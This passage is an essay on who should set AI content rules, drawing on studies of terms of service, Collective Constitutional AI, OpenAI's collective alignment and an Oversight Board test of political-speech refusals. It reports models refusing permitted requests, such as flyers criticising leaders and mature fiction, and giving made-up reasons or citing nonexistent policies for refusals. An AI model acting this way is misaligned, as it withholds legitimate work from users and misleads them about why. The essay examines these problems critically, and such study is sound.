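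Companies' terms of service also weaken the argument that companies should have authority over outputs because they bear responsibility for them. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines the policies of 14 generative AI tools. Thirteen disclaimed responsibility for the output, and twelve made users ultimately liable for both what they typed and what the tool produced.

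Defenders of developers can reply that secrecy and disclaimers are faults in how companies use their authority, and that somebody still has to approve the final text. That is true, but it makes developers' authority conditional on publishing their rules and taking responsibility for the results.

### Users and deployers know their purposes

One reason to defer to the people and organizations using a model is that they know their own context, such as why a character in a screenplay uses a slur or how old a school's pupils are. OpenAI gives another reason, which is that training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Most of its rules are therefore defaults that can be overridden. A model may infer some preferences, such as tone, from the conversation, but it should drop its objectivity only if the user explicitly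 asks.

Personal settings suit people who want different things from the same product. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) found that 55% of app reviews about content policies were dissatisfied and 28% were positive. About 23% complained that censorship prevented mature or violent stories, while 6% complained that inappropriate material got through. A single setting could not resolve both complaints. Gao and colleagues note that social networks commonly let people filter sexual and violent material for themselves, whereas many generative tools prohibit it for everyone.

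OpenAI has relied on competition to limit deployers' restrictions. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* quotes its argument that businesses with overly restrictive rules will lose customers in an open market. A novelist can move to another writing service, but a pupil usually cannot replace the one the school has chosen. Competition also does not protect people whom customers want to insult.

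Users can accept offensive material on their own behalf, but not on behalf of the people it depicts. Meta's standards followed this principle for a celebrity, Taylor Swift. Under these standards, the chatbot was to refuse requests to draw her naked, and it could answer a request for a topless picture by drawing her holding an enormous fish. The user's purpose in making these requests was clear, but that did not make them acceptable. The same standards gave Black people less protection from being demeaned in a paragraph of text.

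Much generated text stays private, so one compromise is to let users adjust the restrictions on text that only they will read. But the developer cannot tell which text will stay private. Twelve of the 14 tools that Gao and colleagues studied had rules on sharing or reusing output, though the companies have little practical ability to enforce them. It is safer to base the limits on content. A setting could allow period slurs in fiction or crude jokes about nobody in particular, but not new abuse of an identifiable person.

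### Targeted groups know the harm

People who have been called a slur know things about it that a developer's staff may not, such as which phrases usually accompany it. Consulting them also corrects an imbalance. Chance and colleagues cite research showing that common datasets and models disproportionately reflect the judgements of white, Western, college-educated people. A developer that consults no particular group is therefore likely to get those people's views by default.

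But the members of a group rarely all agree. The annotators in Chance and colleagues' study disagreed widely about reclaimed slurs, even though they belonged to the targeted communities. A company also hears only from people who are willing to take part. Of the 54 people who answered the study's screening survey, 21 completed the task.

Suppose six in ten Black users want a chatbot to write the reclaimed n-word in dialogue between friends, and four in ten do not. Either a majority vote or a veto would leave one group with nothing. A personal setting could satisfy both when only the user reads the dialogue, but not in a classroom where pupils share a screen. There the developer or the school has to judge how badly the word would hurt and how much the lesson would lose without it. Accounts from members of the targeted group are the best evidence of the hurt, even when they conflict. This is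 a reason to give targeted groups a strong say in which harms a developer looks for, but it does not entitle some members to decide for the rest.

Consulting only American groups leaves out most of the people who may be harmed. Black and gay Americans can say little about caste insults in Tamil. Chance and colleagues also cite a study in which annotators from different countries disagreed on how to label the same text, partly because they interpreted sarcasm differently.

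Governments are poor substitutes for these missing groups, because a model that follows a state's view of acceptable speech can refuse to help people criticise that state. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from five companies for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited Thai law, although the Board had sent its requests from Australia.

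The Board used few prompts and could not determine whether training data, tuning or deliberate restrictions caused the difference. Criticism of a king also differs from a slur. Still, a developer that asked the Thai government to speak for Thai people would fail the people who wanted the flyer.

### The public should set shared rules

Defaults affect people who never chose them, including people who don't use chatbots. This is a good reason to let the public set them. Even people who dislike a rule may accept it if it was made through a fair procedure.

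Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, tried such a procedure in 2023. They recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company's tools did not allow it (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They also excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI, because participants in earlier trials had submitted confused statements.

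Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. Most had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and statements they judged hateful, irrelevant or incomprehensible, which left 275.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other:

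score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose group A has 80% of the participants and group B has the rest, and 90% of group A and 40% of group B agree with a statement. Overall, 80% of participants agree, but the score multiplies the two groups' agreement rates, giving 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. The statement would fail because the cut-off was 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution at the time.

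A simple majority would have accepted the same statement, so the result can depend on the method of counting. Conitzer et al. (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should therefore draw on social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.

Multiplying each opinion group's share of agreement protects a minority of opinion, but it may not protect the people a rule concerns. If wheelchair users made up 5% of each of two opinion groups and all opposed a statement about jokes, while everyone else agreed with it, the score would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and the statement would pass easily. Without data on race, the researchers could not check whether Black participants had been outvoted in this way.

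One remedy is to count the people affected as a third group. The wheelchair users' unanimous opposition would then bring the score to zero. Anthropic considered recruiting through networks such as Black in AI but chose a representative sample as a manageable first step. A later exercise could use both methods. Someone would still have to decide which groups to count separately, and each of those groups would have something close to a veto.

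Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that the public's constitution shared about half its concepts and values with the company's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. A statement that AI should not be trained with the principles of "DEI" was left out because too few participants agreed with it. Opposing statements about individual liberty and the common good were also left out, because the two groups of participants disagreed about them.

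The procedure therefore kept the statements most people already agreed on and dropped the disputed ones. The organisers also combined several statements into a principle favouring the responses that least encourage or express racism or sexism. This principle has no exception for fiction, so taken literally it would count against the racist sheriff's dialogue, though probably few of the people who voted for it were thinking of screenplays.

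Anthropic trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less stereotyping across all nine social categories in a standard test, and people found the two models equally helpful and harmless. This is good evidence that public drafting doesn't have to make a model worse. The comparison shows little about slurs or fiction, because Anthropic trained both models with the same prompts, some of which may have had nothing to do with the public's principles. Anthropic called using the same prompts a likely mistake.

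For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge examples rather than principles. Each person reviewed between five and twenty prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

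The 80% may overstate how well the written rules match public opinion, because the model that applied them had already learned from data on human preferences. About a third of participants lived in the United States, and the other 18 countries had an average of only about 37 each. A minority that makes up 2% of the population in one of those countries would have had less than one participant on average. All participants also had to be able to read English.

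OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI changed its guidance on political content for broad audiences. It did not adopt a proposal on political content tailored to particular people, and it deferred one on erotica. OpenAI did not check with the participants that its proposals reflected what they meant.

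OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-ranked rules. The ban on hateful content had the top rank, so the public had the least influence over the rule that matters most for slurs. The company had a reason for caution, since participants judged single answers without considering effects such as mass political manipulation. But OpenAI chose the examples and made the final decision, so the exercise was a consultation that gave the public no authority over the rules.

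### What users were told when a tool refused

Users need some way to challenge mistakes, whoever writes the rules. In September and December 2024, Gao and colleagues, whose study appeared at the USENIX Security conference, collected policies from 14 tools based in the United States, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. Only the image service CivitAI had its rules on forbidden content in one place. The rules for the other 13 were spread across terms of service, help pages and other documents.

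Five of the 14 tools clearly described a way to appeal without taking legal action. Most of these appeals covered only account restrictions, not blocked prompts or pictures. DreamStudio, an image generator, told users who were unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt.

The researchers also searched Reddit for discussions of moderation in creative work with six of the tools. They found 1,123 relevant posts and analysed a random sample of 130, with 3,839 comments. The discussions showed all six tools blocking malicious requests, and some users were grateful for it. One was glad that ChatGPT's image generator refused to make pornographic fakes that could be used as false evidence of adultery.

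In discussions of five tools, users complained about unclear explanations. Some received only a generic notice or a sentence such as "I can't assist with that request". Others asked the chatbot for a reason and got a made-up one. One user concluded that the word "headshot" was banned because of its violent meaning, although the user had asked for a portrait. None of the image services that blocked particular words published a list of them, so users tried to find the words by trial and error. Some feared that each failed attempt counted towards a ban.

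Appeals worked badly for those who tried them. One user waited five months for OpenAI to restore an account. At Midjourney, the system under appeal in effect decided one user's appeal, which received an automatic reply that the company's "AI moderator" had flagged the prompt as probably breaking the rules.

People who post about moderation on Reddit are more likely than others to have had a bad experience, so these complaints cannot show how often refusals or appeals go wrong. Some of the tools have also changed since 2024. The count of appeal procedures is stronger evidence because it comes from the companies' own pages.

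### Disclosure and appeal in 2026

Developers have made more visible progress on disclosure than on appeals. In March 2026, OpenAI published tests for checking its models against the Model Spec, along with an account of how it writes and approves the document. Users still cannot learn from either which rule, if any, led to a particular refusal.

The Oversight Board found that a model's own explanation of a restriction can mislead users. Some models' outputs cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, such as China's Xi Jinping, but the same models then produced the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. As far as the Board could tell, the policy did not exist. The Board recommended that companies notify users whenever a law, a company policy or government pressure affects an output, and that the notice identify the restriction and the country concerned.

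A notice about a restriction should come from the software that applied it, not from the model. Microsoft's blocklist feature already reports which list caused a block, so this is feasible for at least some restrictions.

Appeals remain rare even on social networks, which have moderated content for much longer than AI developers have. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined 40 platforms and found 25 that explicitly applied their existing rules to AI-generated material. Only two mentioned appeals when describing how they moderate it, though a platform's general appeal procedure may cover such posts too.

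Language models that apply written policies could make it harder for users to appeal moderation decisions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderators' discussions of difficult cases help a community adapt its rules as its norms change. If a company gives those cases to a model, members may lose their influence over the rules and their way to challenge decisions. This depends on whether the model makes the final decision or only sorts cases for human moderators, whom users could still try to persuade.

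No company could have a person review every blocked prompt, but reviewers could examine a sample of the blocks that users dispute. The developer could then publish how often reviewers reverse the decision for each subject, which would show whether requests about disability or Islam are treated worse than others. Reviewers would also need the power to correct the rule itself. If a programmer's software stops at the word "gender", allowing one file helps little while the word remains on the list. They should accept complaints from people without an account, including the targets of generated insults.
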